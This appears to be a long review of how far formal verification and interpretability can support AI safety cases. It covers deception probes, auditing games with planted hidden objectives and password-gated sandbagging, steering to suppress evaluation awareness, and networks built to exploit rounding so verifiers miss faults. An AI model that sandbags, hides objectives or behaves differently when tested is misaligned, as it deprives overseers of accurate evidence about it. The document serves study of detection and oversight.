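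Language is much harder to put into this form, as another VNN-COMP benchmark shows. One of its two classifiers should recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The researchers took one such sentence and generated rewordings. They used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, then found the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier had to determine whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 cases and found that the property held in 418.

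Even a successful proof here covers only the points in the box, and a user could word the question in a way that falls outside it. The box also contains points that match no sentence. The proof applies to a classifier with only about 4,000 parameters, and doesn't cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. A proof about a chatbot's behaviour in office work would need an input set containing every email, document and instruction it might receive, and some reason to believe nothing was missing.

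### Is the proof sound for the arithmetic that runs?

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In a common format with about 16 significant digits, adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53. So computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may add the parts in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

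Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they couldn't guarantee the results of their verifier, Reluplex, because of rounding in its calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, warned that rounding could invalidate other verifiers' guarantees and that researchers rarely discussed the problem. Several later verifiers allow for their own rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this isn't enough, because the proofs are about an ideal network with exact arithmetic, not the one customers run. They altered an image classifier so that its answers depended on the hardware and software running it. Every verifier they tried missed the fault in at least some of the altered versions.

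An honest developer's network is much less likely to behave this way. A proof with some margin, such as a bank of at most 28 degrees when the limit is 30, should usually still hold after ordinary rounding. But a margin doesn't protect against someone who designs the network to exploit rounding. If that is a concern, the reviewer could require the developer to keep the hardware, software and order of operations fixed, and to use a verifier that follows the same order. Another option is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 such verification problems, written in C, for networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

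### Is the verified model the deployed one?

A proof applies only to the weights the verifier analysed, so the ACAS Xu developers would need new proofs for any network they retrained.

Researchers also simplify networks to make them easier to verify. The team that built the VNN-COMP transformers cut the number of layers and replaced one standard component with another. For another benchmark, the same team and its collaborators started from a database system that used a switch to choose between several small networks. Verifiers couldn't easily handle the switch, so the researchers trained a single larger network to do the same job. This is reasonable in research, but a proof about the replacement may not hold for the original.

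The weights are the easiest part to check. A reviewer can compare the cryptographic fingerprints of the file the developer verified and the file in the product. The reviewer must then check the rest of the system, since a proof about a classifier doesn't cover a filter that changes its inputs or a program that ignores its outputs.

### Proofs built from interpretability

A verifier can prove a property without any explanation of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) investigates whether such an explanation can make a proof shorter. It proves lower bounds on how often small transformers correctly pick the largest number from a list.

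The longest proof runs the model on every possible list. If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64^4 runs, or about 17 million, and gives the model's exact accuracy. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64. A shorter proof can use an explanation, for example that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The prover uses the weights to measure how much more the model attends to larger numbers, then calculates the minimum accuracy this guarantees. This takes far fewer steps, but the prover has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so the guaranteed accuracy is usually lower than the true accuracy.

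Shortening a proof therefore tends to loosen its bound, though a better explanation reduces this tradeoff. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A poor explanation makes the bound too loose to be useful, but the bound still holds. A reviewer can judge the explanation by how tight the bound is, instead of trusting the analyst who proposed it.

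The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small irregularities in a model's weights that no explanation covers. Many of them probably cancel out when the model runs, but a worst-case proof must allow for all of them adding up, and the possible error compounds from one part of the model to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, which might scale better but would give up the guarantee.

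They studied only one-layer models on this toy task and couldn't shorten the part of the proof about what the model copies to its output. *Evaluating Explanations* also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Even if the method worked on a large model, a bound on average accuracy would do little to rule out rare harms. A guarantee of 99% accuracy still allows one failure in a hundred, and a model with a hidden objective might act on it much less often.

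### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. The approach requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then checks that the system meets the specification within the world model. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to provide such guarantees, with enough evidence to justify high confidence that the system is safe.

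Critics object that nobody can specify harm or model the world well enough. For an office assistant, the specification would have to distinguish sabotage from tidying up, and the world model would have to predict how people respond to an email. A flawless proof won't prevent a harm if the world model leaves out how that harm comes about. Specification was difficult even for ACAS Xu, a small network with five inputs. Its developers wrote down a property and then decided they didn't need it.

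One reply is to start with narrow systems whose surroundings engineers already understand. For example, one VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks that predict settings for a power grid. Its designers attached the power-flow equations to each network so that a verifier could check whether the settings would overload a line or break another physical limit by more than a set tolerance. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 cases. The designers could state the harm in a formula, though they admit that the variations in demand they allowed don't exactly follow physical laws.

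Supporters can also make the world model cautious by including more bad outcomes than could really happen. Any guarantee in the cautious model then holds in reality too. Formal models used in aviation must also be conservative. But this approach only works if someone has thought of the relevant kind of harm.

Behavioural tests also depend on a specification and a world model, which are implicit in the tasks testers choose and how they score the results. Writing them down would at least let other people criticise them, which is a good reason to ask for both in any safety case. But a tester who reads transcripts may notice a harm that nobody specified, while a verifier checks only the property it is given. A guarantee could justify dropping some tests of a grid controller. For an office assistant, testers would still have to find out whether the world model was right, which would probably take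 much the same tests as before.

### When AI writes the proof

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and wrote some of the proofs in a form that a computer can check line by line. A reader doesn't have to trust the author of such a proof, only the checker and the statement of the theorem. Formal verification has always needed scarce experts, and AI is making this work much cheaper.

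AI can also write the verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, where only the winner settled more cases, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it.

Vibecheck's answers aren't machine-checked proofs, so when it reports that a property holds, the reviewer has to trust a large program that an AI wrote. A safer verifier would also produce a certificate that a much simpler program could check. In the example with two ReLUs, y equals x when x is at least 0, so a counterexample in that case would need x to be at most 1 and also more than 1.5, which is impossible. For a larger network, the certificate lists how to combine many such inequalities to reach a contradiction in each case, and the checker only has to do the arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues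 built a checker of this kind for Marabou, an established verifier. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope eventually to require certificates from every tool.

Network size is still a problem. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down inside a general-purpose theorem prover may crash the prover, since even networks considered small can have tens of millions of parameters. Cheaper expert labour doesn't remove this limit, although AI may find better ways around it.

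Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't help anyone choose the right property to prove. An AI could suggest a thousand properties of a language model and prove the easy ones, and the reviewer would still have to work out whether any of them rules out the harm. When a proof took months of expert work, developers had some reason to prove only properties that mattered. They now have less reason to be selective, so the number of proofs is not a good measure of an application's strength.

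### Aviation's standards for learned components

DO-178C and DO-333 don't fit software that learned its behaviour from data, so a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, has been working on separate rules since 2019. Its main document is a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

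The committee has taken longer than it planned. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025 until mid-September. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting that August, gave June 2026 as the publication target. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development.

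Some of the supporting documents will come even later. EUROCAE set a target of June 2027 for analysing what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Developers of language models rely heavily on this kind of training, so the first edition may leave out the part of aviation's experience they need most.

The authorities have meanwhile been paying for research. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final report of a two-year project to identify concrete ways of showing "learning assurance", EASA's term for confidence in how a component learned. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory and a company called Numalis. In 2023 EASA also published a report with Collins Aerospace on using formal methods for the same purpose. Collins had already given VNN-COMP a realistic example in 2022, a set of networks that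 estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The properties to be checked include that a small sensor error doesn't change the estimate much, and that the estimate falls within a given range under given conditions. In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 cases, and 17 of the properties were false.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify learned components with confidence. A developer who cites aviation as a precedent for replacing tests with proofs can point to an established rule for conventional software, but the joint standard for machine-learning software was still a draft as of mid-2026.

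## Checking that an interpretability method detects what it claims to detect

Interpretability methods lack the guarantee of a sound proof, so a reviewer has to judge them by how often they have detected known faults and how often they have produced false positives. The activation analysis in the hidden-objective request could have used any of several methods, which support different claims.

### How the main methods work

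A language model converts each token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, its activation, and updates the list layer by layer. To train a probe, a researcher collects activations from examples that have some property and examples that lack it, then looks for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest recipe subtracts one group's average from the other's:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

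If the property is deception, μ⁺ is the average activation for deceptive examples and μ⁻ the average for honest ones. The probe scores a new activation by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of θ and adding the results. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for deception and (1, 1) for honesty. Then θ, the difference between the averages, is (2, 0), so the average deceptive example scores 6 and the average honest one scores 2. A new activation of (4, 5) scores 8, so the probe flags it. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the two groups.

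A probe's high score shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, so a "deception" probe may have learned something that tends to accompany deception. One check is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on meaningless labels (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). If the probe learns these almost as well as the real labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

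With a probe, the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for concepts nobody has named. Researchers use one because single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

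Here each d is a direction, each f is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly. The decomposition supports the claim that a certain feature was active at a certain point, but the label is still a guess. Another analyst's dictionary may split the same activations into different features. The sum also leaves a remainder, and the dictionary may have no entry for the concept that matters. If a developer searches the features for hidden objectives and finds none, the search could have missed one for any of these reasons.

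Researchers use activation patching to test whether an activation affects a model's answer. They run the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see how the answer changes. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% on the first prompt, 2% on the second, and 46% on the second after the patch. The patch closes (46 − 2)/(90 − 2), or half, of the gap. This is evidence that the activation affects the answer on these prompts, and researchers can repeat the test on other parts of the model to build up a circuit. The result may not extend to other prompts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, describes a months-long effort at Google DeepMind to find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model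 that handled one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those parts performed worse.

Steering also tests whether a direction affects behaviour. A researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model runs. If the model then lies more, the direction affects lying, though adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction will make a model behave strangely. Adding θ once moves the average honest activation exactly onto the average deceptive one, which gives a natural unit for comparing directions.

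The direction that best steers a model's behaviour may not be the one that best detects it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested both uses on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, directions found by logistic regression detected best, while those found by taking the difference of averages steered best. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), the reverse was true. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection. A developer who shows that a direction changes the model's behaviour therefore still has to show that the same direction detects that behaviour well.

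### Presence and absence

An analyst who finds something suspicious can usually check it by prompting the model. If a feature related to AI regulation keeps appearing, the analyst can ask the model about AI laws and see whether its answers are slanted. If the analyst finds nothing, there is no specific suspicion to check this way.

Even a correct positive finding may not predict what the model will do. Konrad and colleagues report that Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points, in a clinical setting, between detecting hazards from a model's internal representations and detecting them from its output. A supplier who shows that its triage assistant represents a dangerous drug combination hasn't shown that the assistant will warn the nurse. But the gap is also a reason to look inside models, because it means activations can contain information missing from the answers.

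The calculation for a null result is the same as for a passed behavioural test, except that the method's miss rate replaces a concealing model's chance of passing. If the method never raises a false alarm but misses 80% of hidden objectives, a null result lowers the earlier illustrative risk of 10% only to 8.2%. Developers often report AUROC (where guessing scores 0.5) instead of a miss rate. A reviewer needs both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the developer used, because a developer can eliminate misses by flagging everything.

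### How well deception probes transfer

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published an influential deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the start of the same true statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the…". Because they cut the statement short, the probe had to learn to detect whatever the instruction to deceive had changed, rather than recognise true sentences.

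They then tested it on very different material. In one scenario, a model playing a stock trader acts on an inside tip and has to explain the trade to its manager. In another, a model deliberately underperforms on a safety test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.96 in such tests.

Natarajan and colleagues had much less success with the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. On underperformance it was 0.518, barely better than guessing. On questions that put the model under pressure to lie about facts it knows, it was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Because the models differ, this doesn't overturn the original result, but it does mean that a score on one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

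They also tried dozens of other instruction pairs, many aimed at one type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The probe that did best overall averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, which a reviewer couldn't do in practice, raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations contained the information, and probes could find it when they were trained on examples of the right kind of deception, which a reviewer looking for an unknown objective doesn't have.

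A probe can also transfer well to a new topic without detecting what it is meant to detect. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from truths about science. But every lie came from a prompt proposing a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected the game instead of the lying.

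*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on several kinds of truth worked on one another's data but missed sycophantic lies. A probe trained on every kind at once detected them. The original probes also transferred to sycophancy much better before the developer trained the model to be a chatbot. A reviewer should therefore ask for the probe to be validated again after each round of training.

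*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports some progress on the problem. Yoo and Skapars broke activations down into their main directions of variation, then asked a language model to read examples for each direction and judge whether it looked like deception in general or a quirk of the training data. They kept only the directions that looked general. On the insider-trading scenario, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test material itself, but on underperformance it closed only 25%.

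All these scores depend on correctly labelled examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that anyone can yet label examples correctly for strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model that learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to affect what Alice believes. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may just be playing its part. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario about a guard lying to the president, it replied with stage directions. Asked who would write prompts like those in that dataset, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A prompt may also change what a model believes. After being told that it was a different model called Qwen, Gemini was so hard to persuade otherwise that Smith and colleagues think it may have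 been answering honestly.

This makes the low scores somewhat less damning, since a probe may be right to ignore role-play. The same problem weakens the high scores just as much, because the insider-trading scenario is also a role-play. Neither set of results shows how often a probe would miss the kind of deception that worries reviewers most.

### Auditing games

Researchers can partly avoid the labelling problem by planting a flaw themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

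In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first well-known game of this kind in which teams searched for a hidden objective. They trained a model to aim for high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could use the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model.

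Sparse autoencoders helped some of the winning teams, but we can't credit interpretability alone for the difference, because the winners could also search the training data. Marks and colleagues had planted the objective partly through documents that described it, so that search could turn up clues. The game is therefore better evidence for giving auditors wide access than for any single method. It also included no model without a planted objective, so we can't tell from it how often a team would have found an objective that wasn't there.

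The UK's AI Security Institute included models that were not sandbagging in its own auditing games (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). In the final game, a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, although the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, called the blue team, then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes.

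The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelled all three other models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model. The probes did better than the chat-based methods and correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks. But they also flagged models that behaved unusually without sandbagging, and the team found it hard to tell which warnings to trust.

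Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models (five of them in an easier trial game) and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Their red team was also trying to fool the auditors, so the test is closer to auditing a dishonest developer than to finding an accidental fault. Still, a reviewer would most want a null result to be informative when someone may be hiding a problem.

To run more audits, researchers have replaced human auditors with AI agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and inventing citations, each in four versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, making 56 models. Half learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations showing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger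 method. An agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and many generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
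| Chat and many prompts asking the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools used only inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Success on these averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

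Some individual cases were more encouraging. One model was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The investigator exposed this in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in eight using sparse autoencoders, which showed it features about governance that it then asked about. Two chat-based tools reached 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator asked generic questions and missed the cheating. A stronger investigator than Haiku might make better use of such clues.

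If the developer's internal search were as good as the best tool in the table, which has a miss rate of 42%, a null result would lower the 10% risk to 4.5%. At the success rate for the hardest models, the risk would fall only to 8%. Both figures are optimistic because they assume no false alarms. The benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report a planted behaviour in a clean model, because all 56 models had one and the investigator always made ten guesses.

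### Do planted faults predict natural ones?

Auditing games test whether a method can find faults that were deliberately planted in a model. A reviewer deciding whether a developer can skip a behavioural test cares about faults that arise in ordinary training, so these games are useful only if methods that find planted faults also find ordinary ones.

A planted fault may be unusually easy to detect because researchers normally plant it by briefly training a finished model on one narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces. In some experiments, a model is trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. An analyst can often find the word by looking for concepts that are active at the start of the model's reply but absent from the prompt.

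Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that it appeared about equally often whichever way it was planted. Then they tried to detect the quirks with four interpretability methods.

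The results varied widely with the planting method, and no ranking of planting methods held across quirks and models. An activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, helped an investigator identify the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 10.8% when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. It was 16.3% for new models that they trained to imitate the faulty ones. Two models can therefore misbehave equally often even though an investigator is several times more likely to find the cause in one than in the other. A reviewer can conclude very little from a detection rate that a developer measured on only one kind of planted fault.

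The strongest results also came from comparing the faulty model with the original. This is harder with a new frontier model because, although the developer has earlier versions, nobody may know which of them was clean if the fault developed gradually. The tested models had only about a billion parameters and trivial quirks. Larger models might give different results, but there are no good grounds for expecting better ones.

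Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for anything unexpected, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread what a small piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce. When Claude renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

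Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction task. A newer model, Opus 4.8, was given a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the target model's behaviour. Sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations, all of which had succeeded in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another model searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

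The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In a model with a planted fault, a strange concept with no apparent source can reveal the fault, but in the natural cases the cause was already in the prompt among many other possible causes.

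This is the best evidence so far that success on planted faults doesn't carry over to natural ones, but misreading a piece of code is different from pursuing a hidden objective. A model that secretly pursued a goal might well show concepts that don't belong in the conversation, much as models with planted faults do. Karvonen and colleagues also chose behaviours that an edit to the prompt could explain, and they didn't let the predictor use steering or patching, which would have come close to running the experiment itself. The methods might therefore do better on natural hidden objectives than on this task, but nobody has a collection of confirmed examples to test them on.

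For now, a reviewer can give more weight to a method's failure on planted faults than to its success. A method that fails to detect them is a poor candidate for replacing a test, especially if the faults were easy to find, while a method that succeeds has met only a minimum requirement. For stronger evidence, the developer should plant faults in several ways, including some during the main training, and mix in clean models without telling the analysts which are which.

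Developers can also test a method on faults discovered after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. A developer that has had a similar problem could give its interpretability team the faulty version and its predecessor, unlabelled, and see whether the team identifies the fault. These faults have the advantage of not being planted, but developers know of few such cases, and most involve visible faults.

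### Using internal findings to repair a test

Interpretability may help more when the developer keeps the behavioural test. If researchers can find the model's internal representation of being tested, they can suppress it by steering and rerun the simulated office work.

Anthropic corrected tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way in September 2025. Researchers first contrast prompts that look like tests with prompts that don't, which gives a direction, just as for a probe. They then subtract that direction while the model works through the scenarios. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that misbehaviour rose in some of the reruns, so the ordinary results had been somewhat too reassuring.

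Such a rise can be misleading, because changing a model's activations can damage it, and a damaged model may do harmful things that it would never do in real use. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the test with a random direction of the same size. If suppressing the representation of being tested raises misbehaviour from 1% to 6%, but the random direction leaves it at 1%, the representation probably mattered. If suppression doesn't change the rate of misbehaviour, the model may have been behaving well for good reasons, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong thing.

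Planted faults can help here too. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it classified its situation as an evaluation, then used steering to restore its deployment behaviour during evaluation. They knew what that behaviour was, so they could check that the method worked, but nobody has such an answer to check against for a released model.

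Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and for Mythos 5, from June 2026, both use interpretability on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model was aware of a test without mentioning it or was reasoning about its grader. The cards mostly include caveats about how far to trust the tools. These doubts matter less for a repaired test than they would for a waiver, where interpretability replaces the test. The reviewer still has the original test result if the suppression fails, but would have no result to fall back on if a search that replaced the test failed.

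### The dispute over relying on interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an April 2025 essay that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability research was on the right track. He wants the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, which he has suggested might take five to ten years. He also warned that AI was advancing faster than the means of understanding it.

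Roger Grosse, also at Anthropic, had sketched in 2024 how such a tool might support a safety case. The developer would identify "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them. If these features became active more than a handful of times in use, the developer would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. He also described a validation game, in which a red team would try to build a misaligned model that escaped detection. Grosse presented the whole proposal as a hypothetical with unsolved problems and didn't claim that it would succeed.

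*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* raises what is probably the hardest question for this plan. Features of high concern should almost never be active in ordinary use, but researchers label features by reading examples that activate them. If a model has never seriously planned any harm in front of its developer, the developer may have no examples from which to recognise the feature. The developer could create examples by planting harmful plans, but this brings back the doubt about whether planted faults resemble natural ones.

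In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. Hendrycks reports that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Neel Nanda, who leads that work, argued later that spring that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI, though he still wants it as one of several layers of defence. One reason, according to his paper with Smith and Chughtai, is that nobody can measure how reliable a detector is without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, even if a good detector already exists.

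Hendrycks goes further and thinks the search for detailed mechanisms is mistaken. Large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking each molecule. An explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out most of a model measured in terabytes, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases where the model is dangerous. The structureless errors that loosened Gross and colleagues' compact proofs are a version of this problem.

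He would prefer to work with broad patterns of activity, which researchers can read and steer without tracing every step. Probes and steering already work this way, but they have had problems too. Probes transferred poorly to new kinds of deception, and steering towards honesty made the AuditBench investigator perform worse, partly because it produced false confessions from the models. The criticism about unusual cases also applies to behavioural tests, which can only sample a few of them.

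Much of this dispute is about where research money should go over the next decade, so a reviewer deciding this month whether to waive a test doesn't have to settle it. Even Amodei was describing a tool that nobody had finished building, but the developer would have to show that its search is already good enough.

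## Checking that a second analyst would reach the same explanation

A method that reliably detects planted faults may still lead two analysts to different accounts of the same model. This matters when a developer files an explanation with a regulator, such as a description of a high-risk system's "general logic" under the EU AI Act. The regulator can rely on the explanation only if another competent analyst, with the same model and tools, would produce a compatible one. Researchers have tested this kind of agreement mainly for circuits.

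### How analysts find a circuit

An analyst starts with a narrow task. The most studied such task is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary". The analyst then draws the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. An edge joins two components if one reads the other's output. The graph of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges.

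The analyst also needs a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but lacks the information that decides the answer, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an algorithm called ACDC uses the two prompts. ACDC applies activation patching to one edge at a time, copying in what the edge carries on the corrupted prompt. If the model's output stays within a set distance of the original, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. Testing every edge is slow, so many analysts use faster methods that estimate the effects from gradients.

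To check a circuit, the analyst disables everything outside it and measures its faithfulness, which is how well it still reproduces the full model's behaviour. For the sentence about flowers, a common measure is

faithfulness = (circuit's score for "Mary" − its score for "John") / (full model's score for "Mary" − its score for "John")

A result of 100% means that the circuit prefers "Mary" as strongly as the full model does.

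Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much this figure depends on apparently minor choices. The researchers who found the best-known circuit for this task had reported a faithfulness of 87%, but other reasonable ways of testing the same circuit gave results above 100% or below 0%. Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points on one prompt and by 1 point on another, while the circuit prefers it by 2 points on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's total gives 4/5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

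The analyst must also decide what to put in place of the disabled components' activations. Zeros remove everything a component contributes, while an average over similar prompts removes only what varies between them. A circuit tested with averages therefore only has to include whatever picks the right name, while one tested with zeros also has to include whatever makes the model answer with a name at all. Two analysts who choose differently are answering different questions, perhaps without noticing.

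Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example of how setting neurons to zero can mislead an analyst. In a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Doing the same to 12 random neurons, which is the usual check, had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they probably carried no information about any particular city. An analyst who only set them to zero might have reported that these neurons store the model's knowledge of Paris.

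### Mahale's experiment

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how far such choices would change a regulatory filing. The experiment used GPT-2 small on the indirect object task and varied seven choices: the method for scoring edges, the replacement for disabled activations, the type of corrupted prompt, the faithfulness metric, the threshold that determines the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects them. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

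The plan contained 18,480 combinations. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim that a provider might file, such as "early layers, distributed". The first part gives the layers the behaviour mainly depends on, and the second describes the size of the circuit.

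Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two different analyses lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that gave claim c. Mahale also proposes a filing criterion that requires the most common claim's share to be at least 1 minus the regulator's tolerance for disagreement.

Suppose seven of ten analysts say A and three say B. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 46.7%. A tolerance of 20% requires at least 80% of analysts to make the most common claim, so A fails with 70%. If eight of the ten had said A, it would have passed, even though 36% of pairs would still disagree.

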